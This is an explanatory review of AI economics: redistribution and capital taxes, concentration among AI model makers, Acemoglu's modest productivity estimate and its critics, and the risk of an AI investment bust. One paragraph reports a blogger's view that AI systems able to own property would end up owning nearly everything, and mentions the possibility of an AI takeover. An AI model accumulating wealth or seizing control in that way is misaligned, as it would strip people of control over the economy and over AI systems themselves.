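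That is a standard result for an economy in which machines still make workers more productive. It wouldn't hold after full automation, at least in Korinek and Suh's model, because the wage would no longer depend on the number of machines, though a capital tax would still slow growth. Albrecht is also describing wages before the government distributes the tax revenue, so a worker who received a share could still be better off.

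According to the blogger Zvi in *Dos Capital*, the economist Tom Holden replied that governments should tax consumption, because what matters is how much people consume, not how much they own. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in the simplest version of their model. But they object that the tax would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, with very few people.

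### Why economists see a problem policy can solve

When total income rises, a government can in principle compensate everyone who loses and still leave the winners better off. In the ten-household example, a 12.5% tax on capital income raises 200, or 20 for each household. The household with no capital returns to its original income of 60. The median household has 130, and the richest still has 900, three times its original income. This is why many economists can expect a severe rise in inequality and still regard it as manageable.

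Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate*, work out such a scheme for a less extreme case, in which AI replaces only some workers. They divide the workforce into three groups:

- People AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders, whose wages fall.
- People who are needed to build AI, such as machine-learning engineers, whose wages rise faster than GDP.
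- People who do neither, such as nurses and managers, whose wages rise in line with GDP.

A tax on the AI builders can pay for transfers to the workers AI replaces and leave all three groups better off than before AI. To keep the replaced workers' consumption at its old level, the tax rate has to rise at first but can later fall, because the same transfer takes a smaller share of the builders' growing incomes. To let everyone gain equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves. If one company controls AI, taxing its profits could eventually pay for keeping the replaced workers' consumption at its old level, but early on those profits would be too small.

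The model also casts doubt on retraining, the most popular policy among the surveyed economists. The pay gap between AI builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group, so retraining could move people into better-paid work without narrowing the gap.

Jackson and Kanik make redistribution look easier than it would be, because people in their model work just as much however heavily the government taxes them. AI in the model also always needs humans to build it, so the gap they study is mostly between workers. Taxing highly paid engineers would not help if machines replaced engineers too. In that case, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing what it earns. Trammell and Patel add inheritance taxes and rules that would let small investors buy into private companies.

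### Whether displaced workers could still obtain redistribution

These schemes need a government that wants to carry them out. Trammell and Patel discuss an argument that builds on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise. Workers may lose their political power if machines make them unnecessary. A strike would threaten nobody, and a ruling group with a robot army could put down a revolt without popular support.

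Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. As long as it does, they expect redistribution to get easier, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and voters consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. They also argue that power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed, and that AI may spread that ability widely. A commenter on the essay replied that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a state would have a reason to control its citizens more tightly. Zvi also expects an electorate with no economic or military power to lose control of policy, after which any support for people without capital would be charity.

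The objection doesn't depend on full automation. Fortune (2026) pointed out that when growth goes mainly to capital, the tax base and the number of voters who benefit can grow much more slowly than the economy. If bargaining power follows wages, governments would need to set up transfers while most people's work is still valuable, which gives them about three years in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario.

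Zvi's more basic complaint is that the essay and most of the replies assume people will keep owning and controlling the machines. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up owning nearly all of it. None of these models gives that outcome a probability, so they can't show whether extreme inequality is a greater danger than an AI takeover.

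## Economists' analysis of concentration in the AI industry

The main models of full automation assume that competition keeps the price of machine work close to its cost. If a few companies could charge much more, workers could lose their jobs without getting cheaper goods in return. Economists have studied this danger both among the companies that make AI and among the much larger number of firms that use it.

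### Why few companies can build the best models

Economists' analysis of concentration in the AI industry usually starts from *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023). Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question costs very little. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs over the most people. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, because a single producer would supply it at a lower total cost than several companies that each pay to train similar models.

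An invented example shows how fixed costs limit the number of companies. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models whatever the price, and the companies have equal running costs and sell interchangeable models. In a standard textbook model where each company decides how much to supply, n companies each keep 1/n of the price after running costs. Each company then has $100 billion / n² a year to pay for training.

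| Fixed cost per company, per year | Companies that can survive | Price of a service that costs $1 to run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | $1.11 |
| $4 billion | 5 | $1.25 |
| $25 billion | 2 | $2.00 |

With five companies, each sells $20 billion and keeps $4 billion, just enough to pay for its model. If a sixth entered, each would keep only $2.8 billion and all six would lose money. A larger market can support more companies, but if customer spending and fixed costs both rise tenfold, there is still room for only five. Fiercer competition would leave room for fewer. If customers always switched to the cheapest model, prices would fall to running costs and no company could recover the cost of training.

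Scarce inputs also contribute to concentration. Only a handful of firms can make advanced chips, most people who know how to build the best models already work for the leading AI companies, and the big technology companies hold much of the world's private data. Vipra and Korinek expected these shortages to matter much less for models slightly behind the best, so they predicted a concentrated market for the best models and intense competition among the rest.

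They also worried that AI companies would combine with their suppliers and customers. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider by investing in the company, and Google designs chips, trains models on them and builds the models into Gmail. A newcomer may then have to enter several markets at once. OpenAI also gave a few chosen partners early access to GPT-4, which gave them a head start over their competitors.

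### Concentration among the firms that use AI

A concentrated AI industry could still make other industries more competitive, if AI helps small firms catch up with large ones. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model this possibility in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, more productive firms are larger, and they charge higher markups (prices relative to costs) because their customers are less sensitive to price. Any firm can use AI if it pays a fixed cost, for example to retrain staff and reorganise production. Large firms adopt AI first because they gain enough to cover that cost.

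Suppose a large firm sells 40 units, six small firms sell 10 each, and any firm that adopts AI sells 50% more. If only the large firm adopts AI, its market share rises from 40% to 50%, and concentration increases. Once the small firms adopt it too, the large firm's share returns to 40%, and concentration falls again.

When Firooz and colleagues fit the model to US data, the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, so the researchers expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further. But 18% is only slightly above the peak, and in the fitted model only 15.2% of firms use AI, which places the United States at the peak rather than past it. Estimates of adoption also vary widely, and in one survey of senior executives about 70% of firms were using AI.

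The historical data fit the theory only loosely. Firooz and colleagues measured AI use by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the leading firm's share of its industry's sales. Between 2019 and 2025, this link disappeared. But in both periods, markups grew faster in industries that adopted more AI. These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and other changes since 2019 could explain them.

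In the model, average markups could keep rising if AI spreads because it gets cheaper, even while small firms gain market share. Firms that use AI have lower costs and don't pass all of the saving on to customers. Markups eventually fall only if AI spreads because it becomes easier to adopt.

Firooz and colleagues calculate that the best policy in their model is a subsidy of about 3% of AI users' revenue, which would raise welfare by the equivalent of 0.35% of consumption. This small gain depends on the AI industry already being fairly competitive. The model assumes that AI makers charge 50% more than their costs, but new ones keep entering until no excess profit is left.

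### When one company sets the price of AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, look at the opposite case, in which a country buys all its AI from one foreign company. Their paper comes from the NBER conference on transformative AI. They suggest that the model also roughly describes a country whose own AI companies' profits reach few of its people. The process works like this:

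1. Firms in one part of the economy replace their unskilled workers with AI, if it is at least slightly cheaper.
2. The displaced workers crowd into the rest of the economy, which lowers their wages.
3. The AI company typically raises its fees until firms are almost indifferent between AI and people, so production costs fall little and prices stay high.
4. The fees go abroad, and domestic income may fall.

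Athey and Scott Morton use the term "double harm" because displaced workers lose once when AI arrives and again when its price rises. In their model, a firm either automates or doesn't, so a higher price brings no jobs back until it is high enough to make firms give up AI altogether. In most other models, a higher price would help these workers because firms would hire some of them back.

The company can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for using it at all. Access fees leave room for fewer firms, so customers have less variety. Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one formula for a country's real income with AI relative to its real income without it:

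(old unit cost / new unit cost)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new income / old income)

Here α is the share of spending on goods made with AI, φ is the access fee, F is a firm's other fixed costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between different firms' products. The table uses invented figures, with α at 0.5, σ at 5 and, for the monopolist, φ at a quarter of F.

| | Cheap AI | Monopolist's AI |
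|---|---|---|
| Fall in unit cost | 40% | 10% |
| Effect of lower costs | × 1.29 | × 1.05 |
| Effect of less variety | × 1 | × 0.97 |
| Effect of lower income | × 1 | × 0.95 |
| Change in real income | +29% | about −3% |

The same technology makes one country much richer and the other slightly poorer. Firms in the poorer country still buy AI because no single firm takes account of the wages it pushes down or the money that leaves the country. Capping one fee would do little good, since the AI supplier could raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton therefore favour regulating both fees and helping displaced workers move into productive jobs in fields such as teaching and nursing.

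Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that an AI company that cares about more than profit faces a trade-off when it sets its price. If it values overall welfare, it should charge less than the most profitable price, because the efficiency gains outweigh the harm to workers. If it cares mainly about stable employment, it should charge more for a while, especially when its AI would replace low-paid workers. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.) The two papers differ on whether expensive AI protects jobs. High prices protect jobs if firms automate gradually as the price falls, but not if firms have already automated and the seller is only taking a larger share of the gains.

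### The market in 2026

The spending figures suggest that very few companies can compete at the top of the AI industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to $740 billion between them for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). This total overstates the fixed cost of making models, because the companies also use the data centres to answer customers' questions and rent some of them to other companies. Monopolists facing little competition would normally hold back capacity to keep prices high, so the spending is better evidence of high barriers to entry than of weak competition among the companies already in the market.

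Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, work against concentration. The French company Mistral released a very large one in October, and Amazon released Ergo in December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. American companies are also adopting cheap Chinese models. But Ergo is weak evidence that the largest companies face outside competition, since Amazon is one of the four big spenders and rents out the computers on which customers can run it. Vipra and Korinek had already noted that a company can give a model away and earn money from hosting it.

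Market shares have shifted a great deal. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. The HHI is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five companies with equal shares.

| | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 4,558 | 2,086 |
| OpenAI's share | 65% | 34% |
| Share of the four largest companies | about 95% | 81% |

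Du describes the 2026 market as "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The US government lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so by current American standards the market is still highly concentrated.

Prices have diverged as Vipra and Korinek expected. Du estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 13 months, while prices for the most advanced models show no clear downward trend. New competitors can still enter the top class. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for 96% less than OpenAI's. Du concludes that OpenAI's price had reflected market power rather than cost, but this assumes that DeepSeek could make money at its price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell how far low Chinese prices result from efficient engineering,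 commercial strategy or public support.

Many customers haven't switched to cheaper open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. It also reports, in a passage whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, that they account for less than 30% of use. Most firms rely mainly on one model, although the leading models change often. The data come from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They leave out firms that run downloaded models on their own computers, so they may understate open-weight use.

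Low-priced rivals can restrain prices even for customers who don't switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored what other Chinese companies charge since early 2025. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a seller facing such rivals can't charge the maximum fee, because its customers could leave. Their monopoly case therefore doesn't describe the 2026 market, though it could describe a future in which only one company has AI that can do certain jobs.

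### Concentration, market power and political power

Economists can measure concentration fairly well once they agree on what the market is. Dozens of companies sell language models, but far fewer sell models that can do a programmer's work for a whole day.

Market power is harder to measure, because high markups don't always mean high profits. In the five-company example, each company charges 25% more than its running costs but makes no profit after paying for its model. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes tracking several indicators together, including entry by new companies, how easily customers can switch, and access to essential inputs. The importance of each would vary between technologies and over time.

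These tools largely don't measure political power. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership could give AI companies more political influence and make them harder to tax, but their formula has no term for this. Vipra and Korinek worry that large companies will lobby for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company that loses money every year and has little control over prices could still have great influence over a government that depends on its models, and neither falling prices nor a lower HHI would reveal that danger.

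### Whether governments should act early

Most of the Clark Center's European panel backed antitrust investigations of leading AI firms. Vipra and Korinek want governments to act before a monopoly forms, because a merger is hard to undo once valuable technology has changed hands. They favour stronger powers to block acquisitions and close scrutiny of exclusive deals, with break-ups as a last resort. Wheeler (2026) argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let the dominant firms absorb their weaker rivals.

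Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, however, argued that a monopoly case "seems ambitious" against such a young technology with several active companies. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that limiting AI companies' profits too strictly could discourage innovation. OpenAI has lost about half its market share since 2023 without a break-up, which gives some support to waiting. But companies could be keeping prices low today to win customers before raising prices later, which Vipra and Korinek consider possible but very hard to prove.

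Antitrust policy can also conflict with safety. AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Vipra and Korinek (2023) were more sympathetic to such coordination, and suggested that competition authorities specify which safety agreements they would allow. They thought intense competition could push companies to neglect safety research and release dangerous systems too soon. But they did not think monopoly was clearly safer, because a dominant company would have more money to build powerful AI quickly and more influence over the officials regulating it.

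## Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add little to productivity

Most schemes for compensating displaced workers depend on AI making the country much richer. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, doubts that this will happen within a decade. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Other economists have used much the same formula with different inputs and estimated a gain about ten times as large.

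### Hulten's theorem

The calculation uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which shows how savings on individual tasks add up across an economy:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services, of which $5 pays for bookkeeping. If AI lets firms do the same bookkeeping for 20% less, that frees $1 worth of workers and machines to produce something else, so output rises by about 1%, which is 5% × 20%. With several kinds of task, the total gain is s₁π₁ + s₂π₂ + …, where s is each task's share of GDP and π is the percentage cost saving on it. A large saving on a small part of the economy therefore adds little to total output.

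Acemoglu's formula counts a cost saving the same way whether AI replaces a worker or helps one work faster, so a small gain in total factor productivity is not evidence that few people will lose their jobs.

The theorem holds for small changes in a competitive economy, where the last worker in each task produces about as much value as they would elsewhere. Moving a few workers after a small change therefore adds almost nothing to output, so the formula can leave this out. After a large change, the movement of workers affects output enough to make the formula unreliable.

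### The calculation line by line

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| 1. Share of work that AI could affect, weighted by pay | 20% |
| 2. Share of that work in which using AI will pay within ten years | 23% |
| 3. Share of GDP affected (1 × 2) | 4.6% |
| 4. Saving on labour costs | 27% |
| 5. Labour's share of costs in the affected industries | 53.5% |
| 6. Saving on all costs (4 × 5) | 14.4% |
| 7. TFP gain over ten years (3 × 6) | 0.66% |
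| 8. TFP gain per year | about 0.07 points |

The first figure comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 work tasks. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. The second comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, the software that interprets images. Acemoglu extended it to all AI because he had nothing better, and acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step". The 27% is the average from two experiments, one in which ChatGPT helped people finish writing tasks 40% faster and another in which an AI tool made customer-service staff 14% faster.

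Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high, because both experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if success is simple to observe and depends on only a few things, as it does when resetting a password. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the cause can depend on a patient's whole history and nobody has a large set of reliably correct answers for AI to learn from. He classed about 73% of the affected work as easy and guessed that AI would save only 7% of labour costs on the rest, which lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

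GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because firms would also invest more. Acemoglu estimates an increase of 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or up to 1.56% with a large investment boom. An earlier draft estimated a TFP gain of 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned readers that this was the total for a decade, not the annual gain.

### How other economists reach larger gains

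Later in 2024, Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* and got 0.68 percentage points a year. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, keeping each change.

| Change | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Work that AI could affect: 60% instead of 20% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
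| Share of it where AI pays: 50% instead of 23% | 4.3% | 0.43 |
| Saving on labour costs: 40% instead of 27% | 6.4% | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of costs: 57% instead of 53.5% | 6.8% | 0.68 |

The change from 23% to 50% is the best supported. Aghion and Bunel point out that the 23% applies at current costs, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 22% a year, the rate one study found, the share rises to about 50%. The 40% saving is more debatable because it includes an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu left that experiment out because the task was so narrow and well suited to the tool.

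Aghion and Bunel's most important change to Acemoglu's estimate, raising the share of tasks exposed to AI from 20% to 60%, has the weakest support. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities people use at work rather than the tasks they do. The two task-based studies they cite found 19.9% and 18.5%. With Acemoglu's 20% and their other three changes, the estimated productivity gain is 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. With the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable for every input, the annual gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

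The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. The estimate allows for cheaper services in one industry lowering costs in the industries that buy them. But slow-improving industries may take up a growing share of the economy, which would reduce the gain.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues explain the OECD's larger numbers in a 2025 follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They assume that AI saves 30% of all costs in a task, not just of labour costs, which is reasonable if a worker who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. This assumption alone would raise Acemoglu's ten-year total from 0.66% to 1.4%.

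The OECD economists also replace the share of work where using AI is profitable with a forecast of the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. For the United States, the forecast ranges from 30%, if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, to about 60%, if it spreads like mobile phones. Using 60% raises the total productivity gain to 3.6%. The economists also use higher exposure figures, with AI affecting 50% to 80% of tasks in fields such as finance and software and 10% to 30% in fields such as farming and construction. Adding a rough average exposure of 40% for the whole economy to the calculation raises the gain to 7.2%, or about 0.7 points a year.

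The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) falls between Acemoglu's estimate and more optimistic ones. It projects that AI's boost to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that total factor productivity and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would be without AI.

Acemoglu's estimate is at the low end of the published range and is not a consensus view. Most of the Clark Center's panellists either expected AI to raise growth substantially or were uncertain, and very few disagreed. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but call 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline. That would be roughly two percentage points above the recent American rate, an increase many times the one Acemoglu expects.

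### Which inputs AI has overtaken

Acemoglu's assumption about labour cost savings is the most clearly out of date. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programming experiment used a tool built on GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that newer models made consultants, data analysts and managers about 80% more efficient, roughly three times the gain Acemoglu assumed.

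The paper then projects that the gain will grow to 175% and multiplies it by the 19.9% of tasks that AI could affect and a labour share of 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. But a worker who produces 175% more per hour costs 64% less per unit of output, and using that saving instead gives about 7%. The two measures hardly differ for small improvements, but the gap between 7% and 20% shows how unreliable Hulten's formula becomes for large ones. The paper also leaves out the share of affected tasks where using AI would be profitable. Including Acemoglu's estimate of 23% lowers the gain from 7% to 1.7%.

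Acemoglu's result depends more on how much of the economy AI affects than on how well AI does the affected tasks. Even if AI did all of the work in those tasks for free, saving 100% of the labour costs, his other inputs would limit the productivity gain to 2.5% over ten years.

That share now looks too low as well. Du estimates that prices for the cheapest language models have been falling almost as fast as in the fastest decline Svanberg and colleagues considered, which would make AI cost-effective for about 80% of the tasks it could do. Prices for the most advanced models have not fallen as fast, though, and firms also have to pay to connect AI to their data and check its work.

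Reports from workers suggest that Acemoglu's ten-year estimate may already be out of date. His inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs by 2034 (20% × 23% × 27%). In the surveys that Meng and Chen used, Americans reported that by mid-2026 generative AI was saving them up to 2.2% of their working hours. If all of that time had gone into equally valuable extra work, his formula would put the TFP gain so far at about 1.2%, nearly double what he expected in a decade. But workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on things that customers don't value.

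His distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better. AI's most striking recent successes have been in mathematics and programming, where a proof or a program either works or doesn't. Such tasks are difficult for people but easy in Acemoglu's sense, so these successes are weak evidence about how much AI will save in management or teaching, where results are much harder to measure.

### New products and scientific discoveries

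Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new products and new kinds of work, although he accepts that they accounted for much of the benefit of electricity and the internet. He gives three reasons: they are hard to measure, AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and better uses may require new institutions and regulations. The second reason is a judgement about the industry, and a reader who disagrees with it has reason to expect a larger gain. Acemoglu thinks much bigger gains are possible if the industry turns to tools that give reliable information to people such as electricians and nurses.

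Acemoglu also excluded AI's effect on science, because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. That assumption now looks wrong. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and they cite the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

But discoveries take time to affect production. Aghion and Bunel, who also leave research out of their total, note that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but scientists must still test them. How much growth automated research could produce depends on whether steps like this hold back all the others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Acemoglu's estimate alongside models in which such steps do hold back the rest.

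One omitted factor, weak competition, could instead reduce the productivity gains from AI. Aghion and Bunel warn that the large technology companies, which already dominate the supply of data and computing power, could keep innovative newcomers out. They think a similar barrier helps explain why the growth spurt from computers and the internet faded after 2005.

### New tasks that may do harm

Some of what AI adds to GDP could make people worse off. Acemoglu's examples are deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media and cyberattacks. Firms earn money from these or spend money defending against them, and both count towards GDP.

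He illustrates the possible size of the problem with an experiment on American college students. On average, users of TikTok and Instagram valued access at $53 a month as long as their friends were on the platforms, but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew, including themselves, to leave. People may therefore pay for something they wish didn't exist, because being the only one without it is worse.

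Acemoglu treats this as a loss of $19 for each $53 of revenue, or 36%. He applies that rate to the revenue of the big social media and advertising companies plus spending on cyberattacks and defences, which together equal about 2% of US GDP. New activities on that scale would appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. This would cancel most of the benefit he estimates from AI, since in his model a TFP gain of 0.53% raises consumption by about 0.93%.

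Acemoglu calls the figure very speculative, and it is closer to a thought experiment than an estimate. He assumes that AI will create harmful business as large as today's entire social media and online advertising industry. He includes all of Google's advertising in that industry, though much of it helps people find things they want. The figure also relies on data from college students, who may be unusually sensitive to what their friends do. Still, growth figures alone can't show whether AI has made people better off.

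### Acemoglu's position in 2026

After two years of progress in AI, Acemoglu still expects it to boost productivity only modestly, according to *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims* (O'Donnell, 2026). In a February interview, *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (Me, Myself, and AI, 2026), he argued that current incentives push companies towards automation and away from new tasks that complement human skills.

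Acemoglu doesn't dispute that the technology is impressive. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he wrote that there is "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities", but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". Although he expects little growth from AI, he still worries about it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that Acemoglu considers AI dangerous but thinks giving in to fear is the worst response.

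### Why the gains may come late

Electric power took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. In early factories, one large engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine by belt, so machines had to stand where the shaft ran. Replacing the engine with an electric dynamo changed little. The gains came in the 1910s and 1920s, once each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Rinehart (2026) stressed in testimony to the US Senate that this happened only where manufacturers were willing to redesign their factories.

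The comparison doesn't establish when AI's gains will arrive, because the date depends on the starting point. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains are due about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put them in the early 2050s.

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. If a firm has 100 workers making 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year working out how to use AI instead, measured productivity falls by 5%, because the accounts don't count their new procedures as output. If all 100 return to production the next year and make 110 units, measured productivity rises by 16%, although the real improvement is 10%. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson.

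Optimists use the J-curve to argue that today's weak productivity figures hide investment that will raise productivity later. But Acemoglu cites research suggesting that the flat part of the curve lasts at least twenty years for digital technologies, in which case even his own estimate would be too high for the first decade.

By early 2026, some people thought AI's productivity gains had begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the curve's "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues disagree, finding that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the causes of the recent pickup probably predate generative AI, since most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still think large, lasting effects are likely eventually.

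### What the boom has done to the economy so far

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) finds that AI has affected the American economy mainly through spending. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about three-quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

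The rise in share prices had a similar effect, because people spend more when their investments gain value. Together the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Furman's 0.6% is close to Acemoglu's ten-year figure only by coincidence. Acemoglu estimates a lasting gain in what the economy can produce from given resources, while Furman's figure comes from extra demand that could disappear when the spending stops. Furman left productivity out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

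The boom also has drawbacks. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand has pushed up interest rates, which discourages housebuilding and other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that demand from AI firms has raised the price of components and therefore of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues find the effect large enough to raise overall inflation. Through these higher prices, households are paying for some of the boom before they have seen much benefit from it.

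### The risk of an investment bust

A productivity gain of 0.66% would still leave the country slightly richer, but the shortfall would be a danger because companies have invested as though the gain will be far larger. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, though this includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took.

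Current investment in AI fits poorly with Acemoglu's estimate, at least on a rough comparison. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.16% after ten years, which is about $390 billion a year in an economy of today's size. AI companies could still earn back their money by selling abroad, or by taking in money that employers now spend on wages. If the money came from wages, investors would do well but workers would lose income and the country would gain little, which is arguably worse than a bust.

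Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how large a productivity boom would justify the investment in AI. They warn that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity may have to nearly triple. Either the investors or Acemoglu must be wrong by a wide margin, though this doesn't show that it is the investors.

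A bust could happen even if the optimists are right about the eventual gain. If AI is as slow to raise productivity as the dynamo was, loans may fall due and chips may wear out before the gains arrive.

In the Federal Reserve's model, if the data-centre boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but cautions that it is the result of only one model.

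The main reason to doubt that result is that the model treats a fall as roughly the reverse of a rise. Real busts can be worse because borrowers default, and lenders who lose money stop lending to everyone else. How likely that is depends on who has lent to whom, which is unusually hard to see. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for data centres through forms of debt that hide the real risk. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) says the central bank can't see who holds that risk either. Shareholders are exposed too, because seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed firms since ChatGPT's release.

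A bust could also worsen job displacement and market concentration, because firms tend to delay automation layoffs until recessions and the strongest technology companies could buy failing rivals cheaply.

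## Models in which bottlenecks prevent explosive growth

Acemoglu's formula is reliable only for small changes, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over most work. Economists study that case with models of long-run growth, and some of these models predict explosive growth. The main theoretical objection to this prediction is that a few tasks AI can't do would hold back all the others.

### The argument for explosive growth

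The argument for explosive growth has three premises: AI can replace people at nearly all work, the extra output can buy more AI, and AI can come up with new ideas.

In an ordinary economy, there are soon too few workers to operate extra machines, so each round of investment adds less output than the last. AI that could replace workers would end that shortage. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines.

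Suppose $100 of machines makes $50 of output a year without any workers. Each year the owners reinvest half of the output ($25), and a tenth of the machines ($10) wear out. The stock of machines and its output then both grow at a steady 15% a year. If better designs doubled what each machine makes, growth would rise to 40% a year, so a continuing flow of new ideas would make growth accelerate.

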